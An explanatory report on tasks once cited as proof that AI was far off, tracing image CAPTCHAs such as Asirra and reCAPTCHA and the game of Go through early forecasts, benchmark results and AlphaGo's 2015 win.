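# Tasks once cited as proof that AI was far away, and how fast they fell

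## What these claims were, and how to say when a task was done

Between about 2005 and 2015, people often argued that artificial intelligence (AI) still had far to go by naming a task that computers could not do. Most of these tasks, such as telling a cat from a dog or following a conversation, come easily to people. In a well-known 2014 strip from xkcd, a webcomic popular with programmers, a programmer says she needs a few hours to write an app that checks whether a user took a photo inside a national park. To make the app also check whether the photo shows a bird, she says she will need a research team and five years.

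That October the photo-sharing site Flickr put up a web page that did both jobs, according to PetaPixel's *Flickr Responds to XKCD Challenge* (2014). Its engineers wrote that they already had the technology, because a team there had spent about a year getting software to recognise more than 1,000 kinds of thing. The bird check had taken them "less than 5 years to build", according to *1425*, a page about the comic on the fan site explain xkcd, and they thought it could still be improved. The programmer's estimate of the effort was therefore fair, and the joke was out of date only because research teams had already done the work.

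In this report, an informal forecast is a claim, made in an article, paper, talk or blog post, that machines are far from doing a particular task. It is detailed enough for somebody to check later, but it has no probability and often no date. A sceptic is anyone who made such a claim, including people who spent their careers building AI.

Chess set the precedent. In February 1996 the world champion, Garry Kasparov, lost a game to IBM's computer Deep Blue but won the match. In a New York Times story that also ran in The Spokesman-Review as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, the technology forecaster Paul Saffo was already asking "what's the new arbitrary measure?" and suggested the board game Go. Deep Blue won the rematch in May 1997. In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, McDermott (1997) admitted telling an AI class the year before that such a win was many years away. By then commentators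 were hurrying to explain that chess had never needed intelligence, an instance of what people call the AI effect, and they went looking for a harder task.

### Four kinds of claim

Some claims included a time frame. In July 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut said that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", according to The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997). Any computer win before 2097 counts against this forecast, but "may be" could mean anything from a hunch to near certainty. The psychologist Philip Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, complains that pundits leave out the conditions, the time frame and the likelihood, so nobody can assess their accuracy. Hut gave a time frame but no likelihood, so one can work out how many years off the forecast was, but not how overconfident Hut was.

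More often, the claim has no date. In October 2012 Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student in computer vision, titled a blog post "The state of Computer Vision and AI: we are really ...". Strictly, no later event could refute that, since nobody knows how many years "really, really far" is. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy had the same difficulty scoring old forecasts. Its *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* includes a 1964 prediction that a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The prediction came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, recommend extracting whatever part of a prediction can be checked, and warn against weakening or strengthening the claim in the process. For an undated claim, that part is usually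 the task itself, so the fair approach is to report how long the task then took and let readers decide whether that was far away.

Other claims were conditional. In 2007 a Microsoft team presented Asirra, a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs) that asked visitors to pick out the cats from twelve photographs of cats and dogs. The team (Elson, Douceur and colleagues, 2007) wrote in *Asirra* that, "barring a major advance in machine vision", a computer would have at best a 1 in 54,000 chance of solving it. A year later, Philippe Golle's *Machine Learning Attacks Against the Asirra CAPTCHA* described a program that told cats from dogs 82.7% of the time. At that rate, the chance of getting all twelve photographs right is 0.827 to the twelfth power, or about 10%.

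Whether the Asirra claim failed depends on whether Golle's program was itself a major advance. It probably wasn't, since it fed measurements of colour and texture to a standard type of classifier, and in that case the claim failed within a year. If nobody had broken Asirra until after 2012, when machine vision did make a major advance, the same claim would have held.

The hardest claims to judge are those that present a task as a test of understanding. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large," the word "it" refers to the trophy. If "large" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed pairs like this, called Winograd schemas, as a challenge for AI. The introduction to *A Collection of Winograd Schemas*, a public list for which Ernest Davis wrote most of the sentences, describes the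 challenge as "far beyond the current state of the art", which is an ordinary undated forecast. It also states that a program that gets the answers wrong "clearly has serious gaps in its understanding", which is a claim about what a score means. Even if that claim is true, it doesn't follow that a program that gets the answers right has no such gaps. A program that passes settles the forecast, but judging whether it understands the sentences also requires looking at how it found its answers.

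### From hand-written rules to learned ones

One change in method lies behind most of the cases. Before 2012, a researcher who wanted a program to find dogs in photographs usually had to decide what the program should look for. Li and Krishna (2022), in *Searching for Computer Vision North Stars*, recall that most systems relied on hand-designed templates of an object's essential features. The templates failed because dogs look so different across photographs. A dog might be a poodle or a German shepherd, seen from the side or head-on, running or standing in a bandana. A template that covered all this variation would have had to draw on an enormous number of pictures, too many for anyone to design it by hand.

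Many researchers nevertheless thought that hand design was the only serious way to work. In the new prologue to the 2017 reprint of their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton recall that the leading vision conference rejected a paper by Yann LeCun and colleagues on the grounds that it used neural networks and so gave "no insight into how to design a vision system".

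A neural network is a stack of layers of simple arithmetic. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer below, and adjustable weights determine how much each number counts. During training, a computer runs the network on an example with a known answer, calculates how the error depends on every weight, and nudges each weight in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this with millions of examples. The network learns which features to detect this way, so programmers don't have to describe them. Flickr's engineers explained that, in a network trained on photographs, the lowest layer might detect short lines and corners, the next one circles, later ones eyes and beaks, and still later ones heads and wings.

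Deep learning means training networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Researchers had the basic training method in the 1980s. "We just did not have the computers that we needed," LeCun told the magazine Science in *Helping robots see the big picture* (2014). Researchers also had too few labelled examples.

The examples came from ImageNet, a collection of 15 million images that a team under Fei-Fei Li gathered from the internet and sorted into about 22,000 categories. Between 2007 and 2009, the team hired roughly 50,000 online workers to label the images and check the labels. From 2010 it ran a yearly contest on part of the collection. The contest was a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule that people use to compare systems. Programs had to say which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to, and an answer counted as correct if the right category was among the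 program's five best guesses.

The winner in 2010 had an error rate of 28.2%. In 2012 the best entry of the older type had a rate of 26.2%, only two percentage points lower, while the entry from Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton reached 15.3%. Their entry averaged the results of seven networks, but a single network reached 18.2%, which would still have won easily. Each network had 60 million adjustable values and took five or six days to train on two graphics cards. According to Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, the rest of the field switched to deep networks over the next year or two, and by 2015 the error rate had fallen by another factor of three.

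Fifty thousand people labeled the images in ImageNet, but text needs no labeling because the next word of a sentence can serve as the answer. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text. It guesses the next word, and its weights are then adjusted using the actual word. To guess well across a good part of the web, a network has to capture grammar, many facts, and a fair amount about how people and objects usually behave. From about 2018, researchers found that they could use one such model for many language tasks, including translation and answering questions, with little or no extra training for each. Later models also take images and sound.

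### Three dates for one task

Even ImageNet, which has about as clean a record as any task in the field, has up to three possible dates for when computers could do it.

The earliest is the first demonstration, the first public showing that a system can do the task at least sometimes. This standard is easy to meet. The 2010 winner already had the right category among its five guesses for 72% of the photographs, and simpler image classifiers go back to the 1990s.

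A system reaches parity when its score equals the human baseline, the score that people get on the same benchmark under stated conditions. The conditions matter a good deal. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) used five people from the research group's own circle, who tried the ImageNet task with no time limit and had a median score of 81%. By that standard computers overtook people in 2012. The contest's organisers had used a much tougher baseline, set by an annotator who learned many of the categories, practised on a few hundred images, and then made errors on 5.1% of a test sample. Computers passed that mark in 2015. AI Impacts concedes that its five volunteers were not a proper sample, but the tougher baseline rests on even less evidence, since it is the score of one person, the better of two. Li and Krishna's figure of "about 95 percent"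 for human accuracy presumably refers to the same person.

Ordinary use begins when the public can rely on a system for the task. It doesn't always come last. Flickr was already using its network to improve photo search in October 2014, before any program had matched the trained annotator. Photo search is useful even when it makes some mistakes, but a car that misreads one junction in twenty cannot go on the road, and tasks like that can take a very long time to get from a first demonstration to ordinary use. *XKCD 1425 (Tasks) turns ten years old today* (Willison, 2024) describes the bird check from the comic as having gone from "PhD-level to trivially easy" by 2024. Each of the eight cases below gives whichever of the three dates apply.

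### How a good score can mislead

A shortcut is a way of scoring well on a test without the ability it was designed to measure. Golle's program arguably used one, since it separated cats from dogs by colour and texture, without needing any concept of a cat. The people who wrote the Winograd schemas worried about shortcuts from the start. One of their sentences concerns a man whose uncle still beats him at tennis despite being thirty years older, and a program might get it right just because "uncle" and "older" often appear together. The collection's notes therefore include a check of Google's result counts. "Uncle older" had about one and a half times as many results as "uncle younger", but "older" alone was nearly four times as common as "younger", so the presence of "uncle" did not make "older" more likely. Davis and the other contributors treated such counts as very rough evidence.

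Contamination is the presence of test questions or their answers in a system's training data. John Douceur, one of Asirra's designers, described a simple version of the problem to The Spokesman-Review. He said that if the puzzle had only fifteen or so pictures, somebody could spend a weekend storing them in a database, and a program could then look up the answers. Asirra therefore drew on millions of photographs. The ImageNet organisers withheld the answers to their 2012 test images. But the Winograd collection is an open web page with the solution printed under every question, so a language model's training data may include both if it contains text from the web.

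### How the eight cases were chosen

The cases are image CAPTCHAs, Go, speech transcription, translation, Winograd schemas, explaining a photograph, city driving and housework. For each task, a researcher or journalist made a claim about how soon machines would manage it that was precise enough to compare with later results. Most of these claims date from between 2005 and 2015.

The eight claims here are not a random sample. Nobody kept a list of such claims at the time, and a confident mistake is easier to remember than a dull forecast that came true, so mistaken claims are almost certainly over-represented. Open Philanthropy describes the same habit in arguments about whether long-range forecasting works, where writers on each side list a few forecasts that look prescient or a few that failed badly, depending on their view. Driving and housework partly offset this bias, because both took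 longer than their promoters forecast. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) names self-driving cars and housekeeping robots among the long-promised technologies that proved much harder than many people expected. But two cases in eight do not balance the sample, and the number of tasks here that fell early cannot be used to work out what share of all such claims were wrong.

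## Image CAPTCHAs: telling cats from dogs

Unlike most people who call a task hard for computers, CAPTCHA designers had something to lose if they were wrong. Websites relied on their puzzles to keep out spammers, and a programmer who beat one could sell the result. The designers also put numbers on their claims, which makes this case easier to check than most.

### A lock made from an unsolved problem

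In 2000 Yahoo asked Carnegie Mellon University for a way to keep rogue programs out of its chat rooms and email service, according to The New York Times' *A Dog or a Cat?* (2007). The university's researchers devised puzzles that people could solve but computers could not, and Yahoo began asking new users to retype a distorted word. CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing Test to Tell Computers and Humans Apart".

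Von Ahn, Blum and colleagues, in *CAPTCHA* (2003), gave the idea a formal definition. At least a fraction α of people must pass the test with a probability above β, which only an experiment can establish. Any program that passes with a probability above η must also be usable to solve a hard AI problem. A problem counts as hard if no current program solves it to a stated accuracy within a stated time, and if AI researchers agree that such a program would be hard to find. The scheme's security therefore rests on expert opinion about what computers will not do soon. Von Ahn and colleagues compared this to cryptography, which relies on a similar consensus that nobody can factor very large numbers in a reasonable time.

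Luis von Ahn and his colleagues called CAPTCHAs "win-win" because a test nobody can break lets websites tell people from programs, while breaking one solves a useful AI problem. Von Ahn told a reporter for *Up to the Challenge* that the team wanted people to break its puzzles "because we want people to do good AI". The team didn't expect any puzzle to last forever, and noted that many AI researchers thought all such problems would fall eventually, as chess had. A CAPTCHA only has to work for the few seconds a visitor takes to answer it. Once a program can solve one kind, the site can switch to another, and the program can't affect past registrations.

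The definition also shows how a site can widen a small gap between people and programs by repeating the test. If the best program passes 10% of the time, requiring two passes in a row cuts its chances to 1%. Von Ahn and colleagues proved that repetition can widen any gap until people nearly always pass and programs nearly always fail. In general, the number of rounds needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. If people pass 90% of the time and programs 10%, a few rounds are enough. If programs improve to 80%, the gap is an eighth as wide and the site needs 64 times as many rounds, which is more than visitors would tolerate.

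Programs soon caught up on distorted text. Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote one that solved the puzzle on Yahoo's registration page. *Breaking a Visual CAPTCHA* reports that it passed 33% of the time on a harder version, in which a visitor had to find three words in a jumble. In 2005 Microsoft researchers published *Computers beat Humans at Single Character Recognition*. Programs still had trouble working out where one letter ended and the next began, so websites ran the letters together and drew lines through them. People then had trouble reading them too. The chief technology officer of one online employment agency told The New York Times of failing Ticketmaster's puzzle about one time in four.

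### Asirra and the 60% ceiling

Photographs seemed likely to make a better CAPTCHA. Asirra, the cat-and-dog puzzle that Microsoft researchers presented in 2007, was so easy for people that one tester's four-year-old kept asking to play it again. John Douceur, one of its designers, told The New York Times that it was "wildly hard" for software because the animals' positions, the camera angles, the lighting and the backgrounds all varied. The newspaper described a version with nine photographs, but the published version had twelve.

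A program that distorts a word already has the answer, but one that cannot tell a cat from a dog needs labelled photographs to mark the test. Elson and colleagues got theirs for Asirra, their image CAPTCHA, from Petfinder, a website that finds homes for animals. Volunteers at shelters had already labelled its three million photographs and were adding nearly 10,000 a day. In exchange, Asirra put an "adopt me" link under every picture.

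This solution made Asirra depend on a secret database, which von Ahn and colleagues had ruled out in 2003 because anyone who got hold of the database could pass the test without advancing AI. Under their original definition, Asirra was therefore not strictly a CAPTCHA, and the win-win argument never fully covered it.

To test how well a program could do without the database, Elson and colleagues built a simple classifier that used only colour. It labelled 56.9% of photographs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. After consulting the research literature and vision experts at Microsoft, they judged that exceeding 60% would be difficult without a significant advance in the state of the art. A competition page quoted in Hugging Face's *The Asirra data set* later described the consultation as "an informal poll".

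That judgement is the real forecast in this case, and it was bold because it put the limit only about three percentage points above the accuracy already achieved with colour alone. Colour is a poor clue to whether an animal is a cat, and the designers had not yet combined it with anything else.

The chance of passing is the accuracy on one photograph raised to the twelfth power. Guessing passes once in 4,096 tries, and a classifier with 60% accuracy passes once in 459.

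### Where the figure of 1 in 54,000 came from

The best-known number from the Asirra paper, a chance of at most 1 in 54,000, is more than a hundred times smaller than 1 in 459. The abstract doesn't explain the difference, but it probably comes from safeguards described in two patent filings from the same project.

Microsoft's *Human performance in human interactive proofs using partial credit* describes a way to give partial credit to visitors who make one mistake. Someone who labels eleven of the twelve photographs correctly does not pass, but can pass by labelling at least eleven correctly on the next try. In a trial, this cut the share of people rejected after two challenges from 2.8% to 0.4%. The chance that a program would pass by guessing rose only from 1 in 4,096 to 1 in 3,957.

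The other safeguard penalizes repeated failure. *Counteracting Random Guess Attacks Against Human Interactive Proofs with Token Buckets* (Elson, Howell and Douceur, 2009) describes giving each internet address a stock of tokens, say 100. Every answer uses one token, and every correct answer returns a few, say five. A program that mostly fails soon runs out. After that, the server rejects even a correct answer but still awards the tokens, so the program has to answer correctly again before using them up. With five tokens per correct answer, a guesser's chance falls from 1 in 4,096 to about 1 in 3.4 million (4,096 × 4,096 ÷ 5).

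Now suppose the program is a classifier with 60% accuracy. Partial credit improves its chance from 1 in 459 to about 1 in 404. If each correct answer earns three tokens, the second safeguard reduces that to about 1 in 54,400 (404 × 404 ÷ 3). The three is a guess, since the patent application uses five as its example, but the result is so close to 1 in 54,000 that the figure probably came from this calculation. If so, it was based on the same 60% judgement, with both safeguards added, rather than on a separate forecast about machine vision.

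The patent also helps explain the claim that people could solve Asirra 99.6% of the time in under 30 seconds. That pass rate is equivalent to a rejection rate of 0.4%, so it apparently allows for a second try and partial credit. People must have done worse on a single challenge without partial credit. If 2.8% of them failed twice in a row, and the two tries were independent, then about 17% failed each time and 83% passed. If the same people tended to fail both times, the pass rate for one try was higher, but it cannot have been above about 97%.

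### From 82.7% to 98.9%

Golle posted the first version of the attack on Asirra on 24 March 2008, about five months after Microsoft's team presented the puzzle at a conference. The attack's 82.7% accuracy was far above the 60% ceiling, and it raised the chance of passing a plain challenge from the expected 0.2% to 10.3%.

Golle's result also came without the significant advance that the experts thought a program would need. His classifiers were support-vector machines, a method from the 1990s that learns a boundary between two classes of example, and it was already available when the experts made their judgement. They had predicted an accuracy without limiting how a program might reach it, so the result counts against their prediction even if they were thinking of programs that recognise animals and Golle had found a statistical trick instead.

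Partial credit had barely helped a guesser, but it helps a good classifier a great deal, because a program with 82.7% accuracy often gets exactly eleven photographs right. By the patent's formulas, partial credit would let such a program pass about once in six or seven tries instead of once in ten. Golle recommended against using partial credit, but found that the token system still gave some protection. With both safeguards switched on, and three tokens per correct answer, the program's chance of passing would have been roughly 1 in 14, which is the figure to compare with 1 in 54,000.

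Four years later, Parkhi, Vedaldi and colleagues reached 92.9% accuracy on Asirra's photographs in *Cats and Dogs* (2012), still without deep learning. In 2013 the competition site Kaggle released part of the collection and invited the public to do better. The winning entry, in early 2014, reached 98.9% with a deep network of the kind that had won the ImageNet contest in 2012.

| Classifier | Accuracy on one photograph | Chance of getting all twelve right |
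|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 1 in 4,096 |
| Microsoft's colour classifier, 2007 | 56.9% | 1 in 868 |
| The experts' ceiling, 2007 | 60% | 1 in 459 |
| Golle, 2008 | 82.7% | about 10% |
| Parkhi and colleagues, 2012 | 92.9% | about 41% |
| Kaggle winner, 2014 | 98.9% | about 88% |

The Kaggle winner's 88% falls within the human range of 83% to 97% on one plain challenge, so early 2014 is a reasonable date for parity. The date can't be more exact because the human range is inferred from a patent. Golle gave the first demonstration in 2008. Flickr's photo search could presumably tell cats from dogs by October 2014, which would put ordinary use no later than that. On these dates, the task went from "wildly hard" to parity in about seven years, and only the last part of that progress needed deep learning.

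### What a broken CAPTCHA says about vision

The 2008 attack threatened Asirra even though the program was still much worse than people at telling cats from dogs. A CAPTCHA protects a website only if passing it costs an attacker more than the result is worth, and each extra attempt by a program costs almost nothing. Aleksey Kolupaev, a programmer in Kiev who sold CAPTCHA-breaking software for $100 to $5,000 a project, told The New York Times that one success in a hundred was enough: "You just hit the site 100 times, and you break through." Mori made the same point about the program that passed 33% of the time. By that standard, Asirra without safeguards was already vulnerable at a 10% pass rate, when the program still got one photograph in six wrong, compared with perhaps one in seventy for people.

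Some spammers pay people to solve the puzzles for them. If this labour is cheap enough, a CAPTCHA can fail to keep spam programs out even when no program can recognise the images.

The objection is right about security, and anyone who cites a cracked CAPTCHA as proof of human-level vision is claiming too much. But the 2007 forecast was wrong. It concerned accuracy on single photographs, which is a fair measure of one narrow visual skill, and Golle's result contradicted it whether or not a 10% pass rate was enough for spammers. The pass rate for the whole puzzle is a worse measure of progress because it is the accuracy on one photograph raised to the twelfth power, which exaggerates improvements. Between 2008 and 2014, accuracy on one photograph rose by about a fifth, while the pass rate rose more than eightfold.

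The 2003 bargain did not work out as its inventors had hoped either. In 2008, an attack using colour and texture statistics made Asirra unsafe to use on its own, but it contributed little to AI because those techniques were already known. The useful result came in 2014, when the winning method on Kaggle could learn to recognise almost anything. By then, machine vision was advancing for reasons that had little to do with blocking spammers.

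### Text, street scenes and sliders

Distorted-text puzzles lasted longer than Michael Barrett, PayPal's security chief, expected in 2007, when he told The New York Times that they had "hit diminishing returns". One reason was von Ahn's next project, reCAPTCHA, which made puzzles from words in scanned books that text-recognition software had already failed to read. People were solving about 60 million CAPTCHAs a day, at roughly ten seconds each, and reCAPTCHA put that effort to use by adding the answers people agreed on to the digital copies of the books.

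*Using the Winograd Schema Challenge as a CAPTCHA*, by Isaak and Michael, reports that a program could solve this first version of reCAPTCHA with 99.8% accuracy by 2014, and that Google, which by then ran the service, dropped it in March 2018. Breaking the test brought the benefit expected in the bargain of 2003, since a program that can read smudged and faded print can digitise old books without human help.

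Later tests suggest that the puzzles had become harder for people than for machines. Gene Tsudik and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, had about 1,000 people solve ten CAPTCHAs each. PC Gamer's *New research shows bots beat people at convincing computers they're not bots* reports that people read distorted text correctly between 50% and 84% of the time and took nine to fifteen seconds, while programs were right 99.8% of the time and took less than a second. The programs' scores came from other researchers' publications, so people and programs may not have solved the same puzzles. Still, the gap is wide, and CAPTCHAs only work if people do better than programs.

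The next version of reCAPTCHA showed a grid of street photographs and asked visitors to click on, for example, every square with a traffic light. Isaak and Michael cite an attack that solved 70.78% of these image challenges. In *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024), Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer reported solving 100%, compared with 68% to 71% in earlier work. They also found evidence that the service relied heavily on a visitor's cookies and browsing history to decide who was human, which suggests that Google was no longer counting on the pictures to keep programs out.

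Designers have since moved to interactive puzzles, such as dragging a slider until a piece fits, clicking icons in a given order or rearranging a board. By 2025 researchers were building benchmarks from these puzzles, including *Open CaptchaWorld*. In June 2026 a more detailed benchmark, *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues), tested eight general-purpose AI models on ten kinds of puzzle. Each model looked at a simulated web page, clicked, dragged or typed, saw the result, and continued until it submitted an answer or ran out of time or moves.

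On plain pages, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.0% of the puzzles, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 73.8% and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 70.0%. These three and Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved every distorted-text puzzle, and xAI's Grok 4 solved 97.75%. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored 98% on the puzzles most like Asirra, where the task is to pick out the pictures that belong to a category. Clicking icons in the right order was much harder, with Opus 4.6 scoring 55.5% and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each scoring less than 30%. Opus 4.6 solved only 63% of the board puzzles, while Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 88%.

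| Average success | Plain page | Cluttered page | Harder versions (five kinds) | Movements also checked (eight kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 62.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 24.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 37.0% | 26.3% |

Some of the models' remaining difficulty is visual. On harder versions, with more confusing candidates and less room for error, GPT-5.4's score for picking pictures by category fell from 98% to about 25%, and Opus 4.6's fell to 70%. The main results include no human scores, so it isn't clear how many people would also fail these versions. The developers have since replaced all three models with stronger ones, and the averages probably understate what the best systems could do by the end of 2026.

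Pass rates fell most when Song and colleagues checked both the answer and how the model had reached it, including whether the record of its clicks and drags looked plausible. Opus 4.6 put the slider in the right place 98% of the time on plain pages, but passed 10% of the time when they also checked the movement.

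## Beating a top professional at Go

Forecasts about Go are easier to check than most, at least when they include a date, because its rules have hardly changed in more than two thousand years and almost every game ends with a clear winner. The designers of a CAPTCHA, by contrast, can change the puzzle once a program learns to solve it.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on any empty intersection of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move, but a player who surrounds a group of enemy stones removes it from the board. The player who controls more of the 361 intersections at the end wins, after a few points are added to White's total for moving second.

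### Why the chess method failed

A chess program like Deep Blue lists its legal moves, the replies to each, the replies to those, and so on for as long as time allows. It then scores the position at the end of each line and chooses the move that leads to the best score it can force.

Both halves of this method fail in Go. The New York Times put the average number of legal moves at about 35 in chess and 200 in Go. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 1.5 million possible lines in chess and 1.6 billion in Go. The newspaper estimated that a machine as fast as Deep Blue would need a year and a half to look fourteen moves ahead in Go, even if it skipped obviously irrelevant lines.

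The search would also be of little use, because nobody knew how to score the positions it reached. In chess a queen counts as nine and a pawn as one, so adding up the pieces shows roughly who is ahead. Go stones are all alike, and a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of the engineers behind Deep Blue, estimated in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that working out whether one group will survive could take from a thousand to a million positions. A typical game has more than ten such groups, and whether one survives can decide whether its neighbours do.

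Professionals make these judgements by eye and often can't explain them. In the 1990s programmers tried to write this knowledge down. David Fotland's program, The Many Faces of Go, recognised about 1,100 patterns of stones and had some 200 strategic rules, such as "attack a weak group". It was one of the strongest programs of its time, but a decent amateur could still beat it.

### Five forecasts

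Piet Hut based his forecast of a hundred years, "maybe even longer", on that weakness. Hut, a fan of the game, said that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program within a few months. Journalists quoted the forecast for almost two decades. The New Yorker used it in 2014, in a passage reproduced in Wei's *Notch one more for computers*, and Smithsonian repeated it in *Google's New AI Can Beat Human Champions at the Game of Go*.

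Hsu took the opposite view in October 2007, believing that a machine using the same brute force as Deep Blue could reach world-champion level within ten years. Two known methods of skipping useless lines of play would together cut the effective number of choices per move to about its fourth root, from 200 to roughly four. The program would also store and reuse its analysis of which groups were alive or dead. Hsu expected the machine to be a million times as fast as Deep Blue, with a hundredfold gain each from a better chip, from running 480 of those chips together, and from ten more years of progress in hardware.

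Three more forecasts date from 2014. In May, Wired asked Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading program Crazy Stone, when a machine would beat a professional without a head start. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that programs had been improving by about one dan, or amateur rank, a year, and that at this rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade. In July, Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) wrote in *Go-bot, Go* only that programs would "eventually" play as well as the human masters. In the online version, IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, Jonathan Schaeffer, who had written game-playing programs since the 1980s, found it plausible that this would happen soon, though ten years earlier he had not expected it in his lifetime.

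A program beat one of the world's best players in March 2016.

| Forecast | Made | Expected date | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut | July 1997 | about 2097 or later | at least 81 years too late |
| Hsu | October 2007 | by October 2017 | none |
| Coulom | May 2014 | about 2024 | about 8 years too late |
| Bostrom | 2014 | about 2024, if the trend held | about 8 years too late |
| Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto | July 2014 | "eventually" | no date to check |

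Hsu was right about the date but wrong about the method. The winning program did not use brute force, and random sampling, the main rival method, played a large part in its success. Hsu had thought that random sampling would play no significant part in beating the best players.

### Judging a position by playing at random

A program can score a finished game of Go by counting, but scoring an unfinished one is hard. Around 2006 Coulom found a good way to use finished games to judge unfinished ones, called Monte Carlo tree search. The program finishes the game thousands of times with random moves and checks how often each side wins. If the player wins 73% of the random games that begin with move A and only 54% of those that begin with move B, A is probably better.

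To avoid wasting effort on bad moves, the program keeps a tree of the positions it has looked at, with a record of wins and tries for each, and repeats four steps:

1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, follow promising moves down the tree to its edge.
2. **Expand.** Add one new position there.
3. **Play out.** From that position, play random legal moves for both sides until the game is over.
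4. **Update.** Add the win or loss to the record of every position along the path, and forget the random moves.

The first step has to balance moves that have done well against moves that have hardly been tried. A common rule chooses the move with the highest value of w/n + c√(ln N / n), where w is the number of wins in n tries of that move, N is the number of tries of all moves from that position, and c is a constant that sets how strongly the rule favors moves with few tries. Suppose c is 1, one move has won 7 of 10 tries, and the only other move has won 65 of 100. The first scores 0.70 + 0.69 = 1.39 and the second 0.65 + 0.22 = 0.87, so the program tries the first one again. When time runs out, the program normally plays the move with the most total wins because, as Schaeffer and colleagues point out, 65,000 wins in 100,000 tries are a safer bet than 7 in 10.

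The method needs no knowledge of Go beyond the rules, but programs played better once developers added a few small patterns to make the random moves more sensible. In August 2009 Fuego, a program from the University of Alberta, beat the leading professional Chou Chun-hsun in an even game on a small 9-by-9 board. On the full board, progress was quick at first and then slowed. Random games are a poor guide to a fight in which only one exact sequence of moves works. In the final of a Tokyo tournament in March 2014, Crazy Stone lost to its rival Zen because it evaluated a doomed group of stones as safe.

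### What the handicaps predicted

Go has a handy scale for measuring how far programs were behind. A weaker player can start with several black stones already on the board, and the number of stones that makes a game roughly fair shows the size of the gap. From 2008 programs began to beat professionals on the full board with large handicaps. These are the best-known wins up to 2013:

| Date | Program | Professional and rank | Handicap |
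|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Kim Myungwan, 8 dan | 9 stones |
| September 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 8 stones |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba Kaori, 4 dan | 7 stones |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Chou Chun-hsun, 9 dan | 7 stones |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Chien Li-chen, 1 dan | 6 stones |
| March 2012 | Zen | Takemiya Masaki, 9 dan | 4 stones |
| March 2013 | Crazy Stone | Ishida Yoshio, 9 dan | 4 stones |

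From the first row of the table to the last, the handicap fell by five stones in four years and seven months, or about 1.1 stones a year. Four stones are worth slightly less than four extra moves, because Black would have moved first anyway. In a 2026 interview in Lantz's *Go Lives*, the Go teacher Nate Morse values two stones at about one and a half moves, which makes four stones worth about three and a half. At 1.1 a year, the remaining gap would have closed around the middle of 2016, a few months after it actually did.

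The close match is partly luck. The same calculation done in March 2012, after Zen's win, gives autumn 2014. In March 2014 Crazy Stone beat another professional, Yoda Norimoto, again with four stones, and adding that game moves the result to early 2018. All three dates are much closer to the actual date than Coulom's ten years. Bostrom's rate of improvement was almost the same as the one used here, since an amateur dan is worth about one stone, so his forecast of a decade presumably allowed for a wider gap or slower progress.

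Each row of the table is weak evidence. The professionals were of different strengths, and Takemiya and Ishida were former champions in their sixties. MoGo needed one stone fewer against a 1-dan than against a 9-dan in the same month. Most rows record a single game. A program with only a 25% chance of winning at a given handicap could still get into the table, and the table leaves out losses, such as Zen's loss to Yoda with a four-stone handicap on the day Crazy Stone won. A commenter on the blog Isegoria wanted to see Crazy Stone win a match of at least four games against the same professional, who would have time to adjust to its odd style. If each figure could be off by a stone or two, the forecast could be off by a couple of years either way. The matches could support a forecast of the middle or late 2010s, but not of a particular year.

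The line also doesn't show that progress stalled. The handicap was four stones in 2012, 2013 and 2014, and then a new method removed it all at once. Anyone who extends a trend like this assumes that somebody will find a new idea when the current one stops producing gains.

### AlphaGo

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, had the next idea. Its program AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two deep networks, one to address each of the old difficulties.

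DeepMind's researchers trained one network to propose moves, using 30 million moves from experts' games, until it predicted the expert's choice 57% of the time, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. This let the search concentrate on a handful of the roughly 200 legal moves. The researchers then had versions of the network play one another and adjusted the weights to make winning moves more likely. They used positions from these games, each labelled with the eventual winner, to train a second network to estimate who will win from an unfinished position, so nobody had to write down what makes a group alive. During the search, AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the result of a quick playout. It examined thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue had in chess, whereas Hsu had planned for a million times Deep Blue's speed.

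In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. It was the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. CNRS News' *Human vs Machine* reported that the AI world had not expected such progress for another ten years or so.

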